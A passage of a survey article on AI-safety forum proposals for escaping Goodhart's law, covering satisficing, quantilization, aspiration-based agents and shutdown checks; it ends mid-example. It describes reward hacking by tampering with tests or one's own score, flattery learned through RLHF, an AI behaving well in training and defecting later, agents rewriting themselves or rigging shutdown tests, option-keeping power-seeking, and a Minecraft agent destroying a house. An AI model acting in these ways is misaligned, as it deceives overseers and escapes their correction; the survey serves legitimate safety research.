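# Forum proposals for escaping Goodhart's law, and what became of them

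## Goodhart's law and what the forums asked of a remedy

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once people make it a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people have since applied it to school testing, hospital management, research assessment and artificial intelligence. An AI system pursues whatever measure its designers can write down or train into it, and that measure is nearly always a stand-in for what they want. From about 2011 to 2021, a loose group of researchers, writing mostly on four connected websites, proposed ways to keep a capable system from ruining what people want by pursuing the stand-in.

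The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets. A bank would pick the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income, and try to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it half as a joke, and Radix UK's *Big data* quotes his rueful comment that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his academic articles. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*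 (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

### From the optimizer's curse to Goodhart's Curse

A measure can mislead even when nobody reacts to it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. An option's rank depends partly on its value and partly on the error in its estimate, so the highest estimate is likely to be too high. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the paper's simplest case, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has random noise with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, though the chosen option is worth zero.

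Unequal noise makes the problem much worse. *Goodhart's Curse*, a page on the wiki Arbital, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them carry noise with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with noise of $100. The highest estimate among the good actions will be about $12, and the highest among the bad ones about $96. An agent that takes the highest estimate therefore picks a bad action roughly nine times in ten, and its average result is about −$17, which is worse than the −$5 it would average by picking at random.

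The error grows with the number of options. It also arises when an agent never lists its options but moves in small steps in whichever direction raises its estimate, because it will follow an error in the estimate as readily as a real gain. Smith and Winkler's own remedy was to use Bayesian methods to discount each estimate according to its reliability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of Arbital, combined this result with Goodhart's law and called the combination "Goodhart's Curse". Here V is true utility, meaning what people actually want, and U is the proxy, the measurable or learned stand-in that the agent optimises. An agent that optimises hard for U will tend to reach outcomes where U exceeds V, because some of the highest values of U are due to mistakes in U, and a wide enough search finds them. This can happen even if the agent has no malice and no interest in V. A more capable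 agent searches more widely and finds smaller mistakes, so on this account a proxy that worked well for a weak agent may fail for a strong one.

Current language models are trained with proxies of this kind. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its actions; for a language model, it is the probability of each possible reply to a given prompt. A *reward model* is a second network. Developers show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train the network to predict the preference as a score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, they then adjust the policy over many small steps so that it produces replies the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is U, and whatever the people comparing the replies really wanted is V. *Reward hacking* means scoring highly in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding system passes its tests by tampering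 with them. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth interprets the flattery and deception of models trained with RLHF as the same failure, since users reward both.

### The four forums

Many of the proposals are older than RLHF and were meant for hypothetical machines far more capable than any then running. LessWrong was the first of the forums. According to *A brief history of LessWrong*, Yudkowsky started it in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality, after several years of writing with Robin Hanson and others on Overcoming Bias. LessWrong declined in 2015 and 2016, and a team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017.

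The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, wanted a forum with a narrower focus than LessWrong. Academics it sent to LessWrong had wondered why the decision theory sat next to posts about cryonics and Harry Potter. MIRI opened its own forum to invited authors in late 2014, and the first post, *Welcome!*, explained that technical work had "never been entirely on topic" at LessWrong. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced the public launch in March 2015, when the forum already had posts by Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and Vladimir Slepnev. According to *Welcome, new contributors!*, many early users had come from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory, which helps explain why their posts tended to be mathematical.

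Arbital was meant as a successor to Wikipedia. Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and others wrote its alignment pages, which *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles* dates to about 2015 to 2017. Yudkowsky alone wrote roughly a quarter of a million words of them. The project stopped in 2017, and the LessWrong team later rescued the text, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) describes. The last of the four sites, the AI Alignment Forum, opened in October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) explained that it would replace MIRI's forum, take over its archive and automatically copy every new post to LessWrong. The four sites thus had overlapping authors and eventually a single archive.

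### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, thought that "Goodhart's law" covered at least four mechanisms with different remedies. He described them in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), and he and Manheim gave them formal models in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

*Regressional* Goodhart is the optimizer's curse again. The proxy U equals the true utility V plus noise, so selecting for a high U also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but the best player, whom Garrabrant put at 6′3″, is probably better than a random seven-footer. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier version of the scheme, he assumed that V and the noise are independent and equally variable. The expected V is then half of U, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, but the option with the highest score is still the best one to take. Manheim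 and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable because every inexact measure has it, and Garrabrant calls it by far the most benign.

*Extremal* Goodhart is more dangerous. A relationship that holds over the ordinary range may fail at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant's earlier post gives a toy case. Let U be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and let V equal U, except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. Their correlation is above 0.99, but a maximiser (an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected U) chooses 1,000 and gets the lowest possible V. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The designers may have fitted too simple a rule to too narrow a range of cases, or the world may work differently at the extremes, as when wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the readings come out too low. The general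 remedy is to choose a high score, but not one so high that it falls outside the familiar range. Garrabrant names quantilization, which picks at random among fairly high-scoring actions, as one way to do this.

In the *causal* variant, someone intervenes on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, a person notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. The correlation is real, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. This error requires an intervention and cannot come from merely selecting among existing cases. Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who alters the grades comes close, since an AI system that overwrote its own score would be doing the same thing.

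In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody else knows which proxy is in use and exploits it, as when aspiring basketball players lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that people in India bred cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. Garrabrant also includes the AI that behaves well in training, while it is too weak to do otherwise, and pursues its own ends later. He offered only two ideas against this variant. One was to keep the proxy secret, which works on employees but probably would not work on a superintelligence. The other was to pick a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that no adversary can add anything of their own to the winning plan. He said this was not a good solution, and it is the opposite of the remedy for extremal Goodhart, so it could make that variant worse.

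*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that its "regressional" category does not resemble what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because banks that chose the money measure with the steadiest record may well have been choosing partly on luck. Other typologies followed, including Mateusz's in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, but Garrabrant's four categories are the most useful for sorting the proposals.

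### When does the curse bite?

Nobody on the forums settled this. The Arbital page states that the exact conditions "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", and it gives a counterexample to its own thesis. Suppose that U and V follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve, with a positive correlation r. The expected V is then r times U, with both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If the correlation is 0.5, an option six standard deviations above average on U is expected to be three above average on V. The expected V rises more slowly than U, but it keeps rising as long as U does, so maximising U is the best policy available.

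Garrabrant got the opposite result by keeping the correlated bell curve but allowing only points inside a large circle around the centre, which represents the limits of what is possible. Drawing more points and keeping the one with the highest U at first improves both quantities. After enough draws, the chosen point lies at the edge of the circle in the U direction, where V is close to zero. The correlation among ordinary points was the same in both cases, so the shape of the boundary determined the outcome, and a designer is unlikely to know that shape.

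In another Arbital example, a system maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness and ends by filling space with microscopic smiley faces. Real happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, though far fewer than the maximum. The outcome that is best for happiness (V) therefore scores moderately high on smiles (U), but the outcome with the most smiles is worthless on V. The page presents this as a clue to a condition still to be found and doesn't develop it further.

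Two academics, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, later tried to prove something more general with a model, published in 2020, that Neth restates and criticises. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. V increases with all of them and U with only some. Every feature takes resources to produce and has a lowest possible value. If the process of maximising U settles on a final state, every feature that U omits must be at its minimum there. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an omitted feature, use the freed resources to increase a feature that U counts, and score higher.

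That alone does not make the final state bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition called compactness, which concerns the set of all states that reach a given level of V and stay within the budget, ignoring the minimum values. For every level of V, however low, this set must be closed and bounded, so that every feature stays within finite limits. They proved that the condition holds exactly when, for every such proxy and every level of V, there is an omitted feature whose minimum, if low enough, allows optimisation to permanently lower V to that level.

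Neth argues that the condition is both too weak and too strong. In his example, V is x + y, U is x alone, neither feature can go below zero, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. Compactness holds. Maximising U leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so V ends at about 4.25. Someone who started at x = y = 3, with V at 6, loses, but someone who started at x = y = 2, with V at 4, gains slightly because y could not fall below zero. Compactness therefore does not guarantee harm. It is also too strong, because it excludes every V with a lower bound, that is, every view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Yet if one compresses x + y into a range between 0 and 1, the optimiser still goes to the same corner and misses the same best state.

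Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds when every state that maximises V keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising U then never yields the best outcome. *Actual Balance* holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every feasible state that minimises it is worse than the present one. Fully optimising U then leaves things worse than they are now. The second condition is more telling because it compares optimising with leaving things alone, and it is plausible in a world where many unmeasured things matter. But Neth's results concern only where optimisation ends up. They don't show how far one can safely optimise before V starts to fall, which is what the designer of a restrained agent most needs to know. The general question was still open in 2025, when Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi took it up again in *On the strength of goodhart's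 law*.

### What a remedy has to answer

The forum authors were thus designing protection against a danger whose conditions nobody could state, and four questions apply to everything they proposed.

One question to ask of a remedy is what it guarantees and against which of the four variants, since a proof that covers noise may be worthless against an adversary. A designer can also get the definition of the remedy slightly wrong. The Arbital page warns that if a formula for restraint has a loophole that permits a lot of optimization, the curse may well select for that loophole.

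Some remedies require designers to have detailed information about true utility, V. Neth discusses "chill optimization", which means pursuing the proxy and stopping when V begins to fall. Someone must be able to tell that V is falling, possibly long before the effects are visible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed repeatedly switching to new proxies, but this requires knowing how strongly V responds to each feature in each state, which would make a proxy largely unnecessary.

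A remedy can also be judged by how much usefulness it sacrifices, since a machine that never acts is safe from Goodhart's law. Arbital raises the worry that an AI cautious enough to avoid every mistake about human values might never act, and that its programmers would lose patience and switch off the caution in cases that looked safe. Any error in their idea of "safe" could then be exploited.

The final question was whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep the restraint. MIRI's forum sought designs that would still work when a machine "has the ability to modify itself or build successors". If a restraint is added on top of the goal U, an agent that chooses its actions by U has a reason to build a successor without the restraint whenever that successor would score higher on U.

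## Satisficing and mild optimization

The simplest remedy for Goodhart's Curse is to ask an agent for less than the highest possible U. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. On the forums, a *satisficer* came to mean an agent that accepts any action whose expected value passes a set threshold. Most ways of specifying such an agent still allow extreme behaviour.

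### Painting one car pink

The Arbital page *Mild optimization* uses the example of an AI whose users ask it to paint one car pink and want it to stop once the car is painted.

Suppose the designers cap the utility, so that U is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, and more pink cars add nothing. The agent still maximises expected U, which is now the probability that at least one car is pink, so it ranks a plan with a probability of 0.9999 above a plan with 0.999. In an uncertain world no plan reaches 1, because the agent can always paint a spare car or check the first one again. If each small gain in probability takes only a little more energy, the agent still has a reason to use all the energy it can reach.

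The designers could instead put a threshold on *expected* utility, so that the agent accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of producing a pink car. This agent may buy a can of paint and stop. It may equally well choose a plan that takes extreme measures to reach a probability of 0.99999999, because that plan also passes. A satisficer almost always faces exact ties between plans, which are rare for a maximiser. Its safety therefore depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition of satisficing does not specify.

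A comment on an early LessWrong post shows that the two rules also give different results for gambles. Suppose an agent that should make nine paperclips is offered a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number of paperclips is ten, so the gamble passes a threshold of nine. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would consider the same gamble almost worthless.

The Arbital page calls for *mild optimization*, in which an agent does not search very hard in the first place, rather than a cap or a threshold. A mild agent would paint the car without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. The page lists thirteen other names for this, including "soft optimization" and "optimehzation", but gives no formula.

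Mildness also differs from *low impact*, which means changing as little of the rest of the world as possible. A low-impact agent might try as hard as it can to eliminate its side effects. If the measure of impact has even a subtle flaw, an agent trying that hard is likely to find it, and the impact measure becomes another proxy subject to Goodhart's Curse. A mild agent with no concern for impact might still fill galaxies with pink cars if some plan for doing so took little effort. The page therefore recommends combining mildness with low impact and a small, clearly achievable goal.

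### Satisficers that rewrite themselves

The best-known objection to satisficing is older than the Arbital page. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put it forward on LessWrong. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered a satisficer that can change its own code and has found some strategy that passes its threshold. The agent could instead turn itself into a maximiser of U and leave the job to the maximiser. A satisficer sometimes takes an action with a lower expected U than a maximiser would, so

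E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists).

Whenever a satisficer's own strategy would pass the threshold, rewriting itself as a maximiser would pass it too, unless others punish maximisers for being maximisers. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to succeed. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers, unless the designers manage to ban every variant of this rewrite.

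The title overstates the argument, because the inequality shows only that a satisficer may accept becoming a maximiser, not that it prefers to. Several readers objected that an agent whose current plan already meets its threshold has no reason to change anything. The reply was that an agent that stays a satisficer will sometimes fall short of its threshold, and a commenter called BruceyB gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 paperclips or turn them down and receive 10. She would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected result is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can meet her threshold only by becoming a maximiser.

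The example is less general than it looks. Sally's threshold happens to equal the best expected result the game allows, and with a threshold of 8.5 she would not need to rewrite herself. She could also avoid the rewrite by choosing a whole strategy before the toss ("if I win, I refuse the 9") instead of judging each offer as it comes. Armstrong inferred that a satisficer that plans this way would already behave like a maximiser. Another commenter replied that this is true only when a single strategy meets the threshold, because when several do, the original tie-breaking rule still applies.

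An obvious patch is to require that the expected utility never fall below the threshold later. This fails because an agent that has passed the threshold can blind itself or switch itself off. It then receives no new information, so its expected utility never falls.

A satisficer could also cause trouble without rewriting itself, by building a maximising helper to gather resources. The helper might carry on after the satisficer had what it needed. The Arbital page extends this argument to much smaller steps. At many points in its reasoning, a satisficer could take the highest-ranked solution as easily as a random high-ranked one, and it has no reason to avoid the highest-ranked one.

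The page describes the general problem using two properties. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it approves of its own way of making decisions, and so would be content to build another agent like itself. It is *reflectively stable* if it also would not accept a different way of making decisions. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer approves of both satisficers and maximisers. A satisficer's restraint would last only if it ran on fixed procedures and never built anything more complicated than a pocket calculator. The page describes stability as the main open problem for mild optimization. The researchers who proposed quantilization, a formal relative of satisficing, were interested in it mainly because a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, isn't equally content to become a maximiser.

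Armstrong's argument is therefore valid as a warning about what a threshold permits, but it doesn't show what a satisficer will do. Predicting that requires specifying the rule for breaking ties.

### Retargetable decision-makers

A later mathematical result does specify that rule. It concerns power-seeking, in the limited sense of keeping many different outcomes within reach. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the result doesn't depend on optimality.

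Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser goes right in four of them, because death has the highest utility in only two. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks with equal probability among all outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold, here 3. In the two cases where death is worth 0, it always picks a fruit. In the other four, death and one fruit both pass and it picks each half the time, so no case favours death.

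According to the caption of their table, two-thirds of cases strictly favour survival under each rule shown. This is wrong for the satisficer, for which the table's entries show one-third. The theorem still holds because it compares only the cases that favour survival with those that favour death.

A decision rule is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, some swap of the utilities makes it favour the second. Suppose the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. If the larger set is two fruits and the smaller is a single death, for example, n is 2. Then, for every utility function, at least n times as many reshufflings of the utilities lead a retargetable rule to favour the larger set as lead it to favour the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for agents that maximise utility, agents that minimise it, agents that draw k options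 at random and take the best, satisficers that choose at random, and quantilizers that start from a uniform base policy. They also prove it for any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options.

Averaged over the six orders, the maximiser survives two-thirds of the time, as do the satisficer and an agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random. The figure reflects the number of outcomes on each side, not how hard the agent tries. Lower ambition alone therefore doesn't remove the tendency to keep options open, but this doesn't mean that a satisficer pursues power as persistently as a maximiser, or that it would rewrite itself. The theorem for rules that depend only on expected utility would not cover a satisficer that broke ties by some other feature of its plans, such as their side effects.

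The theorem also counts every reshuffling of a utility function equally. Turner and Tadepalli list cases where their results need not cause concern, including AI that shares human interests and AI that nobody can retarget. They suspect that better training methods are more retargetable. For example, a weak learning algorithm that never leaves the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* can't learn to pursue anything beyond it, whatever the reward, but one that explores better can.

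The philosopher David Thorstad denies that we can learn much about real agents from such counts. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he criticises the 2021 theorem but expects much of his criticism to apply to the later ones. In one of his examples, someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements of the values that favour crime, but doesn't make crime more likely.

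Thorstad also proposes replacing the model's single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent only counts sheep. The theorem's logic implies that most agents would then enter Dreamland and stay there. Either they would, and the danger is easy to fix, or they would not because the states in Dreamland are all effectively the same, in which case counting states was already a poor way to predict behaviour.

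This is a strong objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. Designers who ask for one pink car do not pick a goal at random from all its reshuffled versions, and the theorem does not address the empirical question of how far training departs from their intentions. The theorem is still useful against the hope that a threshold and a random choice would by themselves make an agent indifferent to being switched off.

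### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

A threshold of "at least nine" does not rule out plans that produce too much. From 2023, a group around the mathematician Jobst Heitzig worked on agents that aim for a target value, or *aspiration*, rather than a minimum. Their academic project, SatisfIA, is based at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and is seeking funding. Its partners include the AI Safety Camp and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig 2024) collected the project's results for the forums.

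In the basic version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. If the number lies between the lowest and highest expected totals the agent can achieve, a simple method always works: toss a weighted coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise the quantity. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might therefore choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature equals the target. The group wanted an algorithm that meets the target by more moderate steps.

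Their worked example is a household robot that should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy 3 or 6 apples. The robot first works out the range of expected totals for each action: 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for the bus and 0 for staying. It then sets a target for each action, the number in that range closest to 2.5, which is 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying.

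Next the robot picks one action whose target is too high or exact and one whose target is too low or exact, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average 2.5 apples. If it picks walking and staying, it walks with a probability of 5/6, since 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If it picks the bus, whose target is exactly 2.5, it doesn't need to mix actions, but it must set a new target for the next step. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way up the range for the bus, the robot aims a quarter of the way up the range at the market, which is 3.75 apples. It buys 3 apples with a probability of 3/4 and 6 with a probability of 1/4. It reaches the market two times in three, so the overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

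The proof that this always works starts at the last step and goes backwards. The mixing keeps the average right at each choice, and the rescaling keeps it right across each chance event. The proof assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct, that there are finitely many states, and that no state recurs.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extended the guarantee to several quantities at once. The user specifies a region of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit in any mixture of apples and oranges for at most one euro each. For d quantities, the agent computes d + 1 reference policies, whose expected results form the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. At each step, it chooses one action freely and selects others that pull the expected result towards the corners. It shifts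 the target region to fit each action, shrinking it if necessary, then mixes the actions so that the average falls inside the original region, giving the free choice as much weight as possible. The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions in the model. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long the search for reference policies takes, but their experiments suggest that the time grows only in proportion to d.

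Dima and colleagues suggest using the free choice among satisfactory actions to improve safety, by preferring actions that resemble a default policy learned from people or that avoid putting the agent in a position to cause disorder in its surroundings. They warn that fully optimising any of these criteria would bring back the original problem, and recommend a random choice weighted towards safer actions.

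Such an agent answers part of Armstrong's objection, because it would not accept a successor that maximised apples and so overshot the target. It could still accept one that went to extremes to hit the target exactly. The guarantee covers only the expected values of the measured quantities, as the climate example shows, so it doesn't protect V if the user chose the wrong quantities or the wrong target. The algorithm can also lead to locally extreme behaviour. If the agent takes an action whose range doesn't include the current target, it has to maximise or minimise from then on, as the robot does when it walks to the market and buys as little as possible. The protection against Goodhart's law therefore comes from the safety criteria, which carry no guarantee.

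### Checking a plan against a second goal

In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Jeremy Gillen, who has also worked on quantilization, proposed leaving the optimiser as it is and shutting it down when it exploits its goal. Developers routinely hold back some of their data when they train a machine learning model, and if the model does badly on that data, they know it has fitted the quirks of the rest. Gillen wants designers to do the same with goals, by describing a goal in many overlapping ways and holding some of the descriptions back.

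If the goal is a hot cup of coffee on the desk in five minutes, the held-back list might include normal water and electricity use, no loud noises and no change in the number of people in the house. The optimiser plans for the coffee alone. A plan that also passes the held-back list has probably not exploited a loophole, because nobody optimised it to pass. If designers kept rewriting the goal until some plan passed, passing would no longer be evidence that the plan had avoided a loophole.

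The scheme fails if the planner knows about the test, since it would then treat the test as an obstacle. Gillen proposes building the test into the goal, so that the agent pursues a goal g if g is correctly specified and otherwise shuts down. To find out which applies, the agent simulates a planner that pursues only g and doesn't know about the test, then checks the resulting plan against the held-back list. Gillen compares the agent to a patient who has no wish to rig a medical test, because the result determines what to do next. The designers can also make shutdown the more valuable branch, so that an agent that did rig the test would rig it in favour of shutting down.

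The scheme depends on keeping the simulated planner ignorant, which Gillen considers feasible because agents routinely simulate opponents in games. One commenter doubted that the agent would leave the test alone, because a useful agent must prefer some plans to others, and if it can also rank shutting down against each of them, it has a reason to influence the result. Gillen replied that the conditional form of the goal makes a true result valuable to the agent. Another commenter objected that a clever, unexpected solution and a Goodhart failure have the same structure, so blocking one will block the other. Gillen replied that only the failure exploits a gap between the stated goal and the real one. This is right in principle, but the check can detect the gap only if the held-back list contains things that people really want, and making such a list requires some of the information about V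 that was missing in the first place. Gillen offered the scheme as an untested idea and thought it likely to have fatal flaws.

### Language models on bounded tasks

In the discussion of his post, Gillen remarked that current language models rarely produce the extreme solutions that worried the forum authors, perhaps because their training keeps them close to normal behaviour. A reader disagreed, citing a Claude model in *Minecraft* that took apart someone's house when asked to collect wood. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta tested more systematically, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, whether the runaway optimisation familiar from reinforcement learning also occurs in language models.

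In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) placed language models in simple simulations that ran for many steps. Several tasks involved *homeostasis*, which means keeping a quantity near a set level, as the body does with its temperature. Overshooting is then as much a failure as falling short. The tasks included keeping one quantity steady, keeping several steady at once, and balancing goals that have no upper limit.

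The models often began well and then went wrong in recognisable ways, though at different points in different runs. Some behaved like runaway optimisers, and others swung back and forth pointlessly. On the balancing task, an explicit hint to keep the goals in balance improved the results considerably, but a model would still occasionally balance the goals for a while and then stop.

One explanation that Pihlakas and his collaborators consider for the failures is that a model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions, so that a series of increases leads to more increases. If so, the models were drifting rather than maximising a proxy, and a better definition of "good enough" would not have helped. Either way, instructions that described a bounded goal did not keep the behaviour bounded over a long run.

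## Quantilization and its guarantee

Satisficing leaves open which of the acceptable actions an agent should take. In September 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a rule for choosing one. The agent picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might have taken. Taylor called this agent a *quantilizer* and proved a limit on the harm it can do, even when nobody knows what form the harm would take. LessWrong's reference page, *Quantilization*, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

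### Drawing from the top of a base policy

A quantilizer needs a proxy U, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a *base policy*, which is the trusted distribution over actions. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, suggests a base policy that weights actions by how likely a person is to perform them. The agent ranks the actions by expected U and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined base probability reaches q. It then picks one of these at random, keeping their relative odds under the base policy.

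For the exact definition, let P(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy. Let H(a) be the combined base probability of all actions with a higher expected U than a, and T(a) that of all actions tied with a, including a itself. The q-quantilizer takes action a with probability Q(a), where

- Q(a) = P(a)/q if H(a) + T(a) ≤ q
- Q(a) = 0 if H(a) ≥ q
- Q(a) = (P(a)/T(a)) × (q − H(a))/q otherwise.

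The last line deals with actions that straddle the cut-off. Suppose four actions have base probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, from best to worst, and q is 0.1. The best action gets 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Only 0.05 of the second action's 0.15 fits above the cut-off, so it also gets 0.5, and the other two get nothing. Turner and Tadepalli follow Taylor in dividing the leftover probability among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) instead puts tied actions in an arbitrary order. The guarantee holds under both methods.

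When q is 1, the agent copies the base policy. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent approaches a maximiser that considers only actions the base policy might have taken. Whatever the value of q, a quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under the base policy.

If q is not too small, an agent can approximate this rule by drawing a large batch of actions from the base policy, scoring them and picking at random from the top fraction q. Best-of-n is similar but keeps only the highest-scoring sample. Finding one action in the top fraction q takes about 1/q draws, so sampling is impractical if q is one in a billion. The agent would then need a search method that preserved the base policy's relative probabilities among the top actions.

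### A limit on costs nobody has listed

Taylor represented the harm that U overlooks by a cost function c, which gives every action a cost of zero or more. For example, c(a) could be the amount by which action a leaves V lower than doing nothing would, or zero if it doesn't lower V. The designers don't know c. Taylor therefore asked for a policy that meets the following condition for every possible non-negative cost function, which she called the conservative cost constraint:

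expected cost under the policy ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base policy.

A 0.1-quantilizer is thus at most ten times as costly, on average, as the base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times.

The proof is short. A quantilizer multiplies the base probability of each action it keeps by 1/q, or by less at the cut-off, and reduces all others to zero. So Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action. In other words, the *density ratio* Q(a)/P(a), which is how many times likelier an action is under the new policy than under the base policy, never exceeds 1/q. Since c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality. Adding up over all actions gives

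Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a),

which is the constraint.

The bound depends only on how far the agent departs from the base policy, so it would hold even if U ranked the actions in the worst possible order. The bound is therefore useful only if the base policy has a low expected cost. It also covers only a single draw, and the factor can multiply when an agent draws repeatedly.

The cap also limits benefits. If the people whose behaviour forms the base policy have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a cure for some disease, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance, however highly U scores the cure. MIRI acknowledges that such agents give up some of the benefits of very capable AI along with some of the risks.

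### Why no other policy does better

The base policy and many other cautious policies also satisfy the constraint, but Taylor proved that none of them has a higher expected U than the quantilizer.

The first part of the proof shows that any policy that satisfies the constraint must also satisfy the same cap on the density ratio. Suppose a policy takes some action a* with a probability R(a*) greater than P(a*)/q. The constraint has to hold for every cost function, including one in which a* costs 1/P(a*) and every other action costs 0. The base policy's expected cost is then P(a*) × 1/P(a*) = 1, while the other policy's is R(a*)/P(a*), which is more than 1/q, so the constraint is violated. If the base policy never takes a*, giving a* any positive cost and every other action a cost of 0 also violates the constraint, since the base policy's expected cost is zero and the other policy's isn't.

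The policy with the highest expected U under the cap gives the action with the highest U its maximum probability, P(a)/q, then does the same for the next-highest action, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy gives some probability to an action while one with equal or higher U is still below its cap. Moving probability to the second action would raise expected U, or leave it unchanged if the two were tied. The policy built this way is exactly the quantilizer, including the action at the cut-off, which may get less than its maximum.

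This also explains why the agent chooses at random instead of always taking, say, the action at the 99th percentile. An agent that always takes the same action has a density ratio of 1/P(a) for that action, which is enormous if there are many possible actions. All of the hidden cost might lie in that one action. Carey considers the limiting case of a continuous range of actions, in which each single action has a base probability of zero. Any rule that settles on one action then has no guarantee at all, even if it picks the action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour. (A KL penalty, the usual way of keeping a language model close to a base policy, limits the average logarithm of the density ratio rather than its maximum.)

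### A thousand actions and one loophole

To illustrate the bound, suppose an agent has a thousand possible actions, all equally likely under the base policy, and the proxy gives them the scores 1 to 1,000. The action that scores 1,000 is a loophole with a hidden harm of 10,000, and the other actions do no harm. V is the proxy score minus the harm.

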